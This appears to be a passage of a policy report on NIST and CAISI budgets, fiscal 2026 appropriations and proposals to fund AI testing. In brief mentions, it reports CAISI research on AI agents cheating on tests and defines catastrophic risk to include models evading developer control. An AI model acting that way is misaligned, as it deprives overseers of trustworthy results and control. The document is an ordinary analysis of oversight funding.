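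Kratsios moved somewhat toward the critics' position before then. In July 2025, he suggested that Congress give the standards institute "statutory cover," meaning a firmer legal basis for its long-term work. Zhang's account of the event includes no request for money. At the January 2026 hearing, he told Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that "CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reported.

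## July 2025 to January 2026: Congress rejects most of the fiscal 2026 cuts

On January 15, 2026, the Senate passed the bill that set NIST's budget for fiscal 2026. Congress gave NIST about 60 percent more than the year before and more than twice what the White House had requested. CAISI's allowance stayed at up to $10 million, where it had been since fiscal 2024, although Kratsios had told a House subcommittee the day before the vote that CAISI could use more resources. Nearly all of the increase went to outside projects chosen by members of Congress, and the laboratory programs that pay for CAISI received slightly less than before.

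### The Senate and House bills

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its bill on July 17, 2025, and the House Appropriations Committee approved its own on September 10. Both Republican-led committees proposed far more for NIST than the White House had requested. The Congressional Research Service tracked NIST's accounts at each stage. The last row of the table adds the amounts that appropriators specified for CAISI.

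| NIST funding, in millions of dollars | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | Senate bill | House bill | FY2026 enacted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Research account, with earmarks | 857.2 | 707.2 | 1,006.6 | 980.0 | 1,249.2 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction account, with earmarks | 87.8 | 87.8 | 386.0 | 87.8 | 385.9 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,604.5 | 1,279.8 | 1,847.1 |
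| Sum named for CAISI | up to 10 | none | 6 | up to 10 | up to 10 |

The House bill would have funded NIST's manufacturing centers in full but cut funding for its laboratories. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) reserved $271.6 million of the research account for outside projects. That left $708.4 million for NIST's own research, almost exactly what the White House had requested and 17 percent less than the year before. When a House subcommittee first approved the bill, MeriTalk reported that the panel had decided to "toss aside" the proposed cuts to NIST, but that was not true of the cuts to the laboratories.

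The House committee wrote that many agencies with important missions would have to shrink because Congress needed to reverse the growth of the federal government. It limited increases to a few national interests, such as fighting fentanyl and countering China. Within the smaller laboratory budget, it still set aside $54 million for quantum information science, more than five times the most CAISI could receive.

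The Senate committee was much more generous to the laboratories. It told NIST to keep AI research, quantum science, cybersecurity, forensic science and the greenhouse gas measurements that the White House wanted to eliminate at their fiscal 2024 levels. The final act contains $405.3 million in research earmarks, about $134 million more than the House bill. If the additional earmarks came from the Senate's list, the Senate bill would have given the laboratories about $873 million, a small increase. The laboratories eventually received $843.9 million, which is much closer to this estimate than to the House figure.

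NIST's final total was higher than either chamber's version, although final spending totals usually fall between the two. The negotiators seem to have kept both chambers' research earmarks, and they kept about $258 million in construction earmarks that only the Senate had proposed.

### What the committees wanted NIST to test

The two committees gave CAISI fairly detailed instructions for such a small sum. The Senate Appropriations Committee's instructions were in its report on the bill, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), which provided $6 million for CAISI, without the words "up to." The report listed the money under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations," six weeks after the Commerce Department had removed "safety" from the office's name.

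The committee directed NIST to give priority to evaluating and red-teaming AI capabilities "with the potential to cause large-scale catastrophic harm." Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The committee also encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before their release, and to work toward doing so with companies during fiscal 2026. It wanted regular unclassified assessments of foreign models, particularly Chinese ones, to keep policymakers informed of how capabilities and security risks were developing.

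The House committee recommended up to $10 million for CAISI to evaluate the national security capabilities of Chinese and American frontier models. CAISI was to measure the gap between them, estimate the future capabilities of Chinese models and look into Chinese attempts to exploit American ones. The committee also gave NIST 90 days after enactment to report what staff, resources and operational capability the evaluations would require.

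In a separate paragraph that provided no funding, the House committee directed NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and test methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation." (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.) The committee also wanted NIST to highlight the importance of testing models before deployment. This wording was closer to that of the old AI Safety Institute than anything in the tasks the Commerce Department had announced in June.

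Neither committee mentioned loss of control in these instructions. Work on alignment would bear directly on it, and "large-scale catastrophic harm" is broad enough to include it, although the Senate committee's examples were cybersecurity and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. CAISI could therefore cite either report in support of testing whether a model evades oversight, but neither committee instructed it to run such a test.

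The final explanatory statement covers the subject much more briefly. It sets aside up to $10 million "to expand on NIST's AI efforts" through CAISI and "to advance AI research, standards, and testing." The amount and the first phrase come from the House report, and the second phrase from the Senate's. The negotiators adopted the Senate's broader purpose, so the money is not limited to comparisons with China. They also gave up the Senate's firmer wording for a higher maximum.

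Under the explanatory statement, which the House printed in the Congressional Record, the language in both committee reports "carries the same weight" as the statement's own unless the statement or the act contradicts it. NIST was therefore still supposed to prioritize catastrophic risks, work toward testing models before release, compare Chinese and American models and develop methods for alignment. CAISI had a single allocation to fund its share of the work assigned by both committees.

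### The shutdown and the final deal

Neither bill had become law when fiscal 2026 began on October 1, 2025, and the government shut down for a record 43 days. The stopgap law that ended the shutdown in November funded most agencies through January 30, 2026, according to LegiList, a site that summarizes legislation. At the same time, Congress passed full-year funding for agriculture, veterans and its own operations, but not for NIST.

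NIST does not appear to have published an account of how the shutdown affected CAISI, so it is unclear how much testing the center missed. Agencies without new appropriations generally have to stop most work, except to protect life or property. NIST's research money does not expire, so the agency may have been able to keep some people working with funds left over from earlier years. If all of CAISI's staff had stayed home for the whole shutdown, the center would have lost about 12 percent of the year. The timing could have mattered more than the total time lost, because CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary and a company with a model ready in October did not have to wait for the testers to return.

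After the shutdown, the stopgap kept NIST's funding at its previous level for more than two months. Congress eventually settled on the same $10 million for CAISI, so the delay did not reduce its allowance. But until January, CAISI's managers could not know whether they would get the Senate's $6 million, the House's higher ceiling, or no stated sum, as in the White House request.

Appropriators negotiated through December and released a final text on January 5, 2026, as part of a package with two other spending bills. The White House issued a statement supporting it two days later, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis of technology funding in the bill. The House passed the package on January 8 by 397 to 28, and the Senate followed on January 15 by 82 to 15. Trump signed it on January 23, a week before the stopgap was due to expire and nearly four months into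 the fiscal year.

The House also voted separately, 375 to 47, to keep the Commerce, Justice, Science portion in the package (Congressional Record, 2026). This portion had more opponents than the package as a whole, but the margin was still wide for a bill that had divided the parties in committee. Much of that earlier fight had little to do with AI. In *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, their summary of the House version, Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee objected first to cuts to law enforcement, legal services and programs to prevent violence.

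The votes are therefore weak evidence of support for AI testing. A member who voted yes was also funding the FBI, federal prisons, weather satellites and NASA. The White House's backing is also weak evidence, since the package rejected most of the White House's own proposals for NIST.

### $55 million for NIST's AI work, up to $10 million for CAISI

The explanatory statement reserves "no less than" $55 million for NIST's "ongoing" AI research and measurement science, including CAISI's allowance of $10 million. If NIST had spent exactly $55 million and given CAISI its full allowance, CAISI would have received 18 percent of the total. The other $45 million would have gone to the rest of NIST's AI work, such as risk management guidance and research on measurement.

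NIST could also meet the $55 million minimum without giving CAISI any of the money, and spending more than $55 million on AI would not raise the limit on CAISI's funding.

The $10 million matched the existing ceiling, which 24 organizations had cited in the May 2025 letter to appropriators that Public Knowledge posted, so it wasn't an increase. NIST does not seem to have read "expand" in the new statement as adding a second $10 million to the first, though the word could suggest that. In June 2026, Szakal gave CAISI's existing budget as $11.0 million, slightly above the old ceiling and far below $20 million.

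The $55 million minimum was a bigger change. The Senate committee had asked for AI research to continue at its fiscal 2024 level, and the House committee for no less than the fiscal 2025 level. An outsider would have struggled to check either, since NIST's AI work is spread across its laboratories and has no budget line of its own. The negotiators named a dollar amount that the committees could compare with NIST's spend plan.

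Congress did not provide extra money to meet the $55 million minimum for AI, so NIST had to find it in a laboratory budget that had just shrunk by $13.3 million. In March 2026, Szakal said NIST would protect critical and emerging technologies, a category that normally includes AI, along with advanced communications, cybersecurity and measurement services. The remaining research areas would absorb the reduction. Some of those areas may employ chemists and biologists whom CAISI would want to consult about weapons-related tests.

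The appropriators had good reason to worry that agencies would not follow instructions. In July 2025, the Senate committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF had "failed to provide substantive spending plans" for fiscal 2025, which the law required. It responded by restricting the agencies' authority to transfer money between accounts. The fiscal 2026 plans were due within 45 days, by March 9, 2026, but NIST's was still under review in the executive branch on March 27. Appropriators also required agencies to give 45 days' notice before formal layoffs. The Senate committee had wanted 90 days and the House committee 30.

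These protections apply to whole agencies and could help CAISI indirectly. For CAISI's own funding, appropriators relied on a nonbinding statement that set no minimum, even though they had just seen the department neglect a reporting requirement written into law.

### A 60 percent increase and a 1.5 percent cut

NIST's own figures, which Szakal presented in March and June 2026, show where the additional money went.

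| NIST funding, in millions of dollars | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Upkeep of NIST facilities | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| **Total without earmarks** | **1,157.0** | **1,183.9** | **+26.9 (2.3%)** |
| Earmarks for outside research projects | 0 | 405.3 | +405.3 |
| Earmarks for outside construction projects | 0 | 257.9 | +257.9 |
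| **Total** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **+690.1 (59.6%)** |

Earmarks account for $663.2 million of the $690.1 million increase, or 96 percent. NIST passes this money to universities and other nonprofit organizations that members of Congress named. It can't use the money to hire a CAISI engineer or pay for computing time. The projects may also take up some NIST staff time, because the House committee directed NIST to oversee them as carefully as it would projects with any other outside partner.

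The act gave NIST a higher total than in any of the previous ten years listed by the Congressional Research Service, before adjusting for inflation. But it cut the laboratories' budget by about 1.5 percent, leaving it 5 percent below its fiscal 2023 level.

The increase looks larger when measured from fiscal 2025, which had no earmarks because Congress had funded the government with a full-year stopgap. The total rose about 27 percent from fiscal 2024, when NIST had $303 million in earmarks.

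Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee said in the committee's *Bill Summary* that the bill rejected the White House's proposal to cut NIST research by $150 million and instead provided $1.25 billion for research in fields such as AI, quantum science, cybersecurity and carbon dioxide removal. Nearly a third of the $1.25 billion was earmarks. Some of those projects may well involve AI or quantum science, but the comparison is misleading because the $150 million cut would have fallen on NIST's own laboratories. Congress rejected about $137 million of that cut and accepted the rest.

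At its full $10 million, CAISI would get 0.5 percent of NIST's total budget, 0.8 percent of the budget without earmarks, or 1.2 percent of the laboratory money. The laboratory share is a better measure of CAISI's priority within NIST than the share of the total, because CAISI competes for money with the laboratories and not with the earmarked projects. The laboratory share barely changed from the year before, although the same $10 million had then been 0.9 percent of the total.

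Apart from earmarks, facilities upkeep was the only part of NIST's budget that grew. The agency planned to use the money for roofs, structural repairs, new chillers in Boulder, and starting to renovate and expand the central utility plant at its main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. These projects addressed the complaint about NIST's buildings in the May 2025 letter. However, about $57 million of the $128 million was for costs that recur every year.

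### What the appropriators were defending

The leading appropriators mostly justified the bill as a way to compete with other countries. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, said it would strengthen American competitiveness by supporting advanced research, protecting sensitive technologies and attracting private investment. Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House committee, said it would help counter China's growing spending on basic research, and listed AI alongside quantum technology and advanced manufacturing. In their summary, Democrats attacked Trump's "draconian, misguided funding cuts" and presented AI as one of several promising fields of research. None of them singled out frontier model testing as a reason to restore NIST's budget.

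Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had organized the May 2025 letter, saw more support for AI in the result. Its president, Brad Carson, said that lawmakers in both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI," and listed standards for evaluating AI risk among the efforts that needed federal money. His description of Congress's priorities better fits the two other efforts he listed. Congress increased funding for the office that enforces export controls on chips and provided $30 million for a program that gives researchers access to computing power. For risk evaluation, it kept an old funding cap and set a minimum for work already underway.

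Still, some appropriators cared about AI safety. Someone on the Senate committee wanted NIST to prepare for catastrophic risks and test models before release, and the House committee asked for work on alignment while proposing to cut the laboratories by 17 percent. Both committees also named CAISI, a small program they could have let disappear after the White House left it out of its request.

Congress restored most of the money as part of a general defense of science, though. It gave the agencies in the Commerce, Justice, Science bill $15.2 billion more than the White House had requested, including $5.6 billion more for NASA. NSF received $8.75 billion, although the White House had wanted to cut its budget by more than half. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), from COSSA, an association of social science organizations, called NSF's outcome "a significant win."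 NIST's laboratories fared much like the rest of federal science. If Congress had protected them for the sake of AI testing, CAISI's allowance should have been the easiest thing to increase.

Local interests are also a strong explanation, particularly for the parts of NIST's budget that did best. Congress restored all $175 million for the manufacturing centers, which operate in every state. It told NIST not to reduce their number and reserved at least 85 percent of the money for the centers themselves. The full bill also contained more than $1.7 billion in earmarks, according to Federal Budget IQ, with more than a third of that going through NIST. Appropriators made NIST's earmarks binding in the text of the act, which they did not do for CAISI's money.

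The earmarks may have helped the laboratories indirectly by giving members, who had gone without them in fiscal 2025, a reason to pass a regular bill. Otherwise, Congress might have passed another full-year stopgap, without the $55 million minimum for AI or the new instructions on testing. But a stopgap at the previous year's level would have given the laboratories $857.2 million, $13.3 million more than they got from the regular bill.

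The negotiators could have avoided the laboratory cut by trimming NIST's earmarks by 2 percent. Another 1.5 percent would have been enough to double CAISI's allowance.

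## February to September 2026: what CAISI did with its money, and how much more it was said to need

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on January 23, 2026, but OMB took eleven weeks to release NIST's research money in full. The law gives OMB 30 days after enactment to apportion a year's funds, according to the *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit critical of the administration's budget practices. On February 21, a day before that period ended, OMB (2026) gave NIST another 15 days' worth of money. It added 15 more days' worth on March 6, and on March 20 it extended the funding through April 10. On April 10, OMB apportioned the research account for the whole year, 47 days after the deadline.

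If each installment was proportional to the number of days it covered, each 15-day letter released about $35 million for NIST's laboratories. CAISI's share would have been about $400,000 if it had its full $10 million for the year. That is enough to pay salaries, but a careful manager would hesitate to sign a year-long contract for computing time or offer someone a permanent job.

The delay doesn't seem to have been aimed at AI testing, because the March 6 letter also covered NIST's construction money and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's main operating account. NIST's research account began the fiscal year with about $76 million in regular funds left over from earlier years. NIST could have used a little of that to keep CAISI's plans on schedule, but it does not appear to have reported whether it did.

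After April 10, OMB was no longer holding back much of NIST's money. It had divided about $908 million for NIST's general research work among the four quarters of the year, and NIST could commit 90 percent of it by the end of June. That total included some of the leftover money. CAISI did not have a separate line, although the earmarks did.

OMB also attached only one footnote to NIST's April apportionment, a routine one about paying old bills. The apportionment included no spend plan, which can add conditions on the money, and placed no funds on "unallocated" lines, where agencies can't spend them. OMB was stricter with some other agencies. Protect Democracy counted 182 apportionments for fiscal 2026 that included spend plans and 167 that placed funds on unallocated lines.

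### The missing spend plan

NIST's spend plan was due on March 9, but Szakal still listed it as under executive branch review on June 16. By then the House had drafted NIST's budget for the following year. NIST does not appear to have announced when the review ended.

The plan's lateness probably did not block CAISI's money, because OMB had released the research account without making it conditional on the plan. But the delay left Congress with little to check, since the plan was supposed to show how NIST would meet the $55 million minimum for AI and how much of that would go through CAISI. More than eight months into the fiscal year, the best public figure for CAISI was the $11.0 million in Szakal's slides, which he gave as the starting point for a proposed increase. Neither NIST nor OMB appears to have published how much CAISI had committed by the end of September.

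NIST may have protected the office. In March, officials told the agency's outside advisory committee that they would absorb the cut to the laboratories without layoffs by letting people leave, slowing hiring "in non-priority areas" and reducing grants and contracts, according to the meeting's minutes (NIST). AI was a priority, so CAISI should have been among the last offices affected. But the officials also complained that they could not use any of the research earmarks for administrative costs, so NIST staff had to manage $405 million in outside projects without additional money for the work.

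CAISI may also have had some money from outside the annual appropriation. *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, a page on the apportionment-tracking site OpenOMB, shows a $5.7 million transfer to NIST from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government technology projects. The money was for a project called "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future." In April 2026, OMB still listed $5.2 million in NIST's research account under the fund's name. If this was the same money, NIST had committed less than a tenth of it before fiscal 2026 began. The $5.2 million equaled nearly half of CAISI's annual budget, but the records do not show whether CAISI ran the project.

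### Four heads in six months

CAISI's leadership was less stable than its funding. Austin Mayron was acting director in February, according to an agenda for the advisory committee (NIST). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the administration hired a permanent director in April and fired that person within days. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July.

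A department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the outset (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting head. Less than four months earlier, he had still been waiting for Senate confirmation as NIST director. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks, but more than three months later, on November 8, ABC News reported that CAISI still did not have one.

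By late October, the office had also been renamed for the second time in 17 months, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

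NIST's public presentations do not give CAISI's headcount or computing budget. If an engineer costs roughly $250,000 a year with benefits and overhead, $11 million would pay for about 44 people and leave nothing for computing, travel or contracts. CAISI probably had well under 44 staff, and ABC News reported that it had lost people.

### What the office produced

CAISI produced a respectable amount of work for its size. By March 2026, it had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a study of how far those models repeat Communist Party narratives, and research on how AI agents cheat on tests. In a briefing that month, NIST credited CAISI with draft guidelines on automated evaluations and listed related publications on statistical methods and on monitoring AI systems after release. About 400 people and organizations had responded to CAISI's request for advice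 on securing AI agents. CAISI was planning further guidelines on agent security and on how developers can prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs.

CAISI also had a growing list of tasks unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Two of the five focus areas it presented in March were spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to use American AI. With the White House science office, it was hosting roundtables on what discouraged hospitals, schools and financial companies from adopting AI. NIST expected these to produce a "roadmap of CAISI AI evaluation projects to lower barriers." Such projects may well be useful, but they would compete with weapons-related tests for the same few engineers.

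CAISI then stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. CAISI may have continued testing and shared the results only with developers and other agencies, as its agreements allow, but outsiders could no longer tell what the $10 million was buying. A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the halt in publication, since publishing a finished report costs little compared with producing it.

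NIST kept some role in public testing. In late July, it introduced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

### Borrowed experts and outside tests

CAISI relied heavily on people it did not pay. Besides the agencies in the TRAINS taskforce, it worked with Carnegie Mellon University, the research institute RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. More than 290 organizations belonged to NIST's AI Consortium. As of March, CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies.

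CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation tools, produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale released the set in October 2026 and ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On average the models answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent.

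Scale's more worrying finding was that the models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale provided the capacity to build the test. CAISI could hardly have produced such a test as cheaply alone. But the first benchmark appeared about 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025. Developers on a busy release schedule could release several generations of models in that time.

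### The comparison with Britain

People who wanted a larger budget for CAISI often pointed to the UK AI Security Institute. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the British institute had ten times CAISI's staff and ten times its funding, in a statement collected in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) from Senator Young's office.

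The comparison leaves out much of the American work. NIST's $55 million minimum for AI also covered work outside CAISI, though even all of it is well below $80 million. The TRAINS agencies pay their own experts, whose time is not counted in CAISI's budget. The British institute presumably also gets help from other parts of its government, so counting such help only on the American side would be misleading too.

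AI engineers generally earn more in the United States than in Britain, so a dollar buys less of an engineer's time at CAISI than at the British institute. But the agreement between the two institutes may spare CAISI some duplicate work.

The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so the gap is wider relative to national income, with Britain spending about 60 times as much on its institute. That ratio is a measure of priority rather than of how much money CAISI needs, because testing a model for help with cyberattacks costs much the same in either country.

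The cost of one demanding evaluation would be a better guide to what CAISI needs, but the office does not appear to have published such a figure. DualChem gives some idea of the labor involved. It covered only chemistry, yet it needed subject experts, doctoral-level reviewers and runs of about 30 models. CAISI's work also covers cyberattacks, biology, the security of AI agents and Chinese models. A thorough test also has to measure how much a model helps a real attacker, which can require far more than a set of questions.

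### The bill to put CAISI into law

In June 2026, the House Science Committee considered a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law for five years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the acronym.

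Under the bill, CAISI's director would have to evaluate American and adversary frontier AI systems, including for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers could voluntarily agree to classified and unclassified tests. The director would also track AI progress in rival countries, support voluntary standards and work on defenses against seven kinds of attack, from data leaks to theft of a model's abilities. CAISI would have no power to regulate and could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent. It would not have to publish its evaluations, so the bill would not have prevented the lack of publications that Congress noticed in August.

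Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient" at the committee's meeting on June 25. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, arguing that the center would have too many responsibilities for the lower sum, but withdrew the amendment. "It is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required," he said, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He expected to have a better idea when the bill was ready for a full House vote.

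The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also suggested in his opening statement, posted by the House Science Committee, that CAISI's funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments." But he warned against authorizing the center in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill." He did not say whom he was worried about, though he may have been thinking of House members who would accept a small voluntary testing office but object to a program costing $600 million over six years.

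The committee then approved the bill unanimously at $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor and the committee's chairman had both just called that too little. They may have wanted to secure the office's legal status first and settle the amount later. But because the $100 million proposal had been withdrawn, no member had to vote on it. The unanimous vote is therefore better evidence that members supported having a testing office than that they supported giving it the money its supporters thought it needed.

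The $20 million was also below the $28 million the White House had requested for CAISI for fiscal 2027. Because House rules treat an authorized sum as a cap on later appropriations, opponents could in principle have used the bill to object on procedural grounds to appropriating the full $28 million. The House often waives such rules, so the practical risk was probably small.

H.R. 9363 does not appear to have become law by early December. In the fall, the administration gave CAISI a different name from the one in the bill.

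### The cap on technical experts

Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a limit of 15 on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary appoint these experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, roughly $290,000. Obernolte again acknowledged that no one yet knew the right number of experts.

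At the maximum salary, 15 experts would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, which is less than a quarter of the $20 million and less than 5 percent of a $100 million authorization. The cap therefore mattered at least as much as the dollar amount for anyone who wanted CAISI to compete with AI companies for senior engineers. Raising only the amount would have paid for more computing, more contractors and more staff at ordinary government salaries.

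The drafting was also ambiguous. The limit applies to appointments "under this subsection," and the same subsection contains the general power to hire the center's other employees. Read literally, the limit could restrict the whole center to 15 people, though Congress almost certainly did not mean that.

### Other proposals, with and without a sum

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed less money. His *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) would authorize $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027 alone, which would preserve the existing allowance for a year. NIST's existing power to recruit critical technical experts lasts five years, and the bill would also extend that to seven.

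The outside groups were no more precise. On April 21, 2026, ARI (2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittee, asking Congress to increase both the $55 million for NIST's AI work and the $10 million for CAISI. A year earlier, ARI's coalition had asked for $47.7 million, but this time the signers named no figure. That made the request easier for a varied coalition to support and for appropriators to satisfy with a token increase. The signers also described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, although it was only a ceiling.

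Carnegie Mellon and Public Knowledge signed both letters. Anthropic signed the 2025 letter but not the 2026 one, which no leading frontier developer signed. By August, OpenAI had separately urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News.

| Proposal for CAISI in 2026 | Sum | Period | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 explanatory statement | up to $10 million | FY2026 | In effect |
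| Lieu's bill | $10 million | FY2027 | Introduced |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | FY2027–2032 | Approved by House Science Committee |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | FY2027–2032 | Withdrawn |
| ARI's April letter | more than $10 million | FY2027 | Sent to House appropriators |

The two bills and the amendment would only have authorized money, not provided it.

The range from $10 million to $100 million reflects different ideas of what CAISI should do, as well as different views about spending. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released in June, lists at least 17 duties for CAISI, compared with eight in H.R. 9363. The draft's duties include labeling AI-generated content, building test facilities with allies and analyzing outside audits of frontier developers. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts was the lead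 Democrat on the draft.

The draft also addresses loss of control directly, which neither the White House nor the appropriators had done. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, by "evading control" of its developer or user. CAISI would analyze audits of how well developers manage such risks. H.R. 9363, which Obernolte took to the committee later that month, does not mention loss of control. The director could still test for it under a general power to evaluate "any relevant" AI system, but CAISI would not have to.

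H.R. 9363 was one of ten AI bills that the committee approved that day. Six of the other nine would give NIST more work, according to a House Science Committee summary. Among other things, NIST would have to collect reports of flaws in AI systems, develop templates for documenting models, study how to detect AI-generated content and find better ways to measure data centers' energy and water use. NIST would probably do much of this outside CAISI, but it would have to fund the work from the same shrinking laboratory budget unless appropriators added money.

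### Whether more money would help

A small budget is easier to defend if CAISI only has to coordinate experts who work elsewhere. The Energy Department already has experts on nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency has experts on cyberattacks. Rebuilding either group inside NIST would be wasteful and probably impossible. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat what it did with DualChem "across any domains" the government cares about.

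However, borrowed experts have other jobs, and their own agencies decide how much time they can spare. Scale sells evaluation services, so the government needs enough in-house expertise to judge whether a test is sound and what its results mean. Fenkell himself thought the government had to do the analysis and make the policy decisions. Partnerships can make each test cheaper, but CAISI still needs a core of permanent staff to choose the tests, check them and keep the questions secret so that developers don't train models on them.

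A stronger objection to a large increase is that CAISI might not be able to use it well. It can't easily hire AI researchers when companies would pay them several times as much. NIST already struggles to keep the operators of its research reactor, who leave for much better-paid private jobs, and the pay gap for AI researchers is far wider. In March, NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit AI researchers faster, which suggests it had not solved the problem. A larger budget also wouldn't let CAISI require a company to hand over an unreleased model.

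Despite these limits, CAISI could have used more money in March. It already had agreements with three frontier developers and could have tested their models more thoroughly. It could also have bought computing time or hired contractors without new hiring authority. IFP had estimated earlier in 2026 that even $26 million a year would leave CAISI unable to take part in some of the work the Action Plan had assigned it. The objection is stronger from the summer on, when the office had no permanent director and had stopped publishing. A large increase then could have gone unspent for months.

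The right amount is uncertain partly because AI is advancing. More capable models have more abilities to test, and a set of test questions becomes less useful once models have learned the answers. H.R. 9363 would authorize the same $20 million in 2032 as in 2027, with no adjustment for inflation. At 3 percent inflation, the 2032 amount would be worth about $17 million in 2027 dollars.

But better AI can also make testing cheaper. CAISI already used language models and its automated attack system for work that would otherwise take people much longer, so it is unclear how quickly the cost of adequate testing will rise. Congress sets appropriations every year and could appropriate more than an outdated authorization specifies. Rapid progress in AI is therefore a better argument for reviewing the budget often than for any particular sum.

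H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Secretary to send Congress an annual report on CAISI's budget and any shortages of skilled staff. It would also allow, but not require, the secretary to study how much funding the center needs and recommend an amount to Congress.

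## April to December 2026: the fiscal 2027 request and Congress's response

In April 2026, three months after Kratsios said that CAISI could use more resources, the White House asked Congress to raise the office's budget from $11 million to about $27 million in fiscal 2027. Its previous request had left CAISI out. The new request also proposed cutting funding for the rest of NIST's laboratory work by about 17 percent. By December 6, Congress had enacted neither change, and CAISI was still operating under a stopgap law due to expire five days later.

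### One increase among many cuts

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested $853.9 million for the agency, $993.2 million less than Congress had provided for fiscal 2026. Two-thirds of the difference was earmarks, which the White House did not ask Congress to repeat. Excluding earmarks, the proposed cut was $330 million, or 28 percent, the same percentage the White House had proposed a year earlier.

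The White House again proposed ending federal support for the manufacturing centers, which would have saved $175 million. It would also have canceled the $40.2 million increase for the upkeep of NIST's buildings. The remaining $114.7 million in cuts would have come from the laboratories. AI was the only program for which NIST requested an increase.

| NIST laboratory programs, in millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change from FY2026 |
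|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI, including CAISI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | +17.0 (30%) |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 | −28.0 (31%) |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 | −19.4 (34%) |
| Communications and cybersecurity | 135.2 | 135.2 | 128.1 | −7.1 (5%) |
| Core measurement research and services | 388.8 | 332.0 | 284.7 | −47.2 (14%) |
| Exploratory research | 26.4 | 25.4 | 20.0 | −5.4 (21%) |
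| Advanced manufacturing research | 44.9 | 43.4 | 35.9 | −7.5 (17%) |
| Resilience and fire research | 52.8 | 51.2 | 42.2 | −9.0 (18%) |
| Neutron research center | 55.0 | 53.3 | 45.3 | −8.1 (15%) |
| **Total** | **857.2** | **843.9** | **729.2** | **−114.7 (14%)** |

NIST puts the quantum and biotechnology cuts slightly higher, at $29.5 million and $20.4 million, because it added an allowance for inflation to each program before calculating the cut.

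Quantum science and biotechnology had both grown quickly in fiscal 2026, while core measurement work shrank. The request would have returned quantum science to its fiscal 2025 level and biotechnology to slightly below its own. NIST wrote that its budget "protects investments in critical, emerging, and digital technologies," listing AI, quantum science, biotechnology, communications and cybersecurity, but it proposed to cut all of them except AI.

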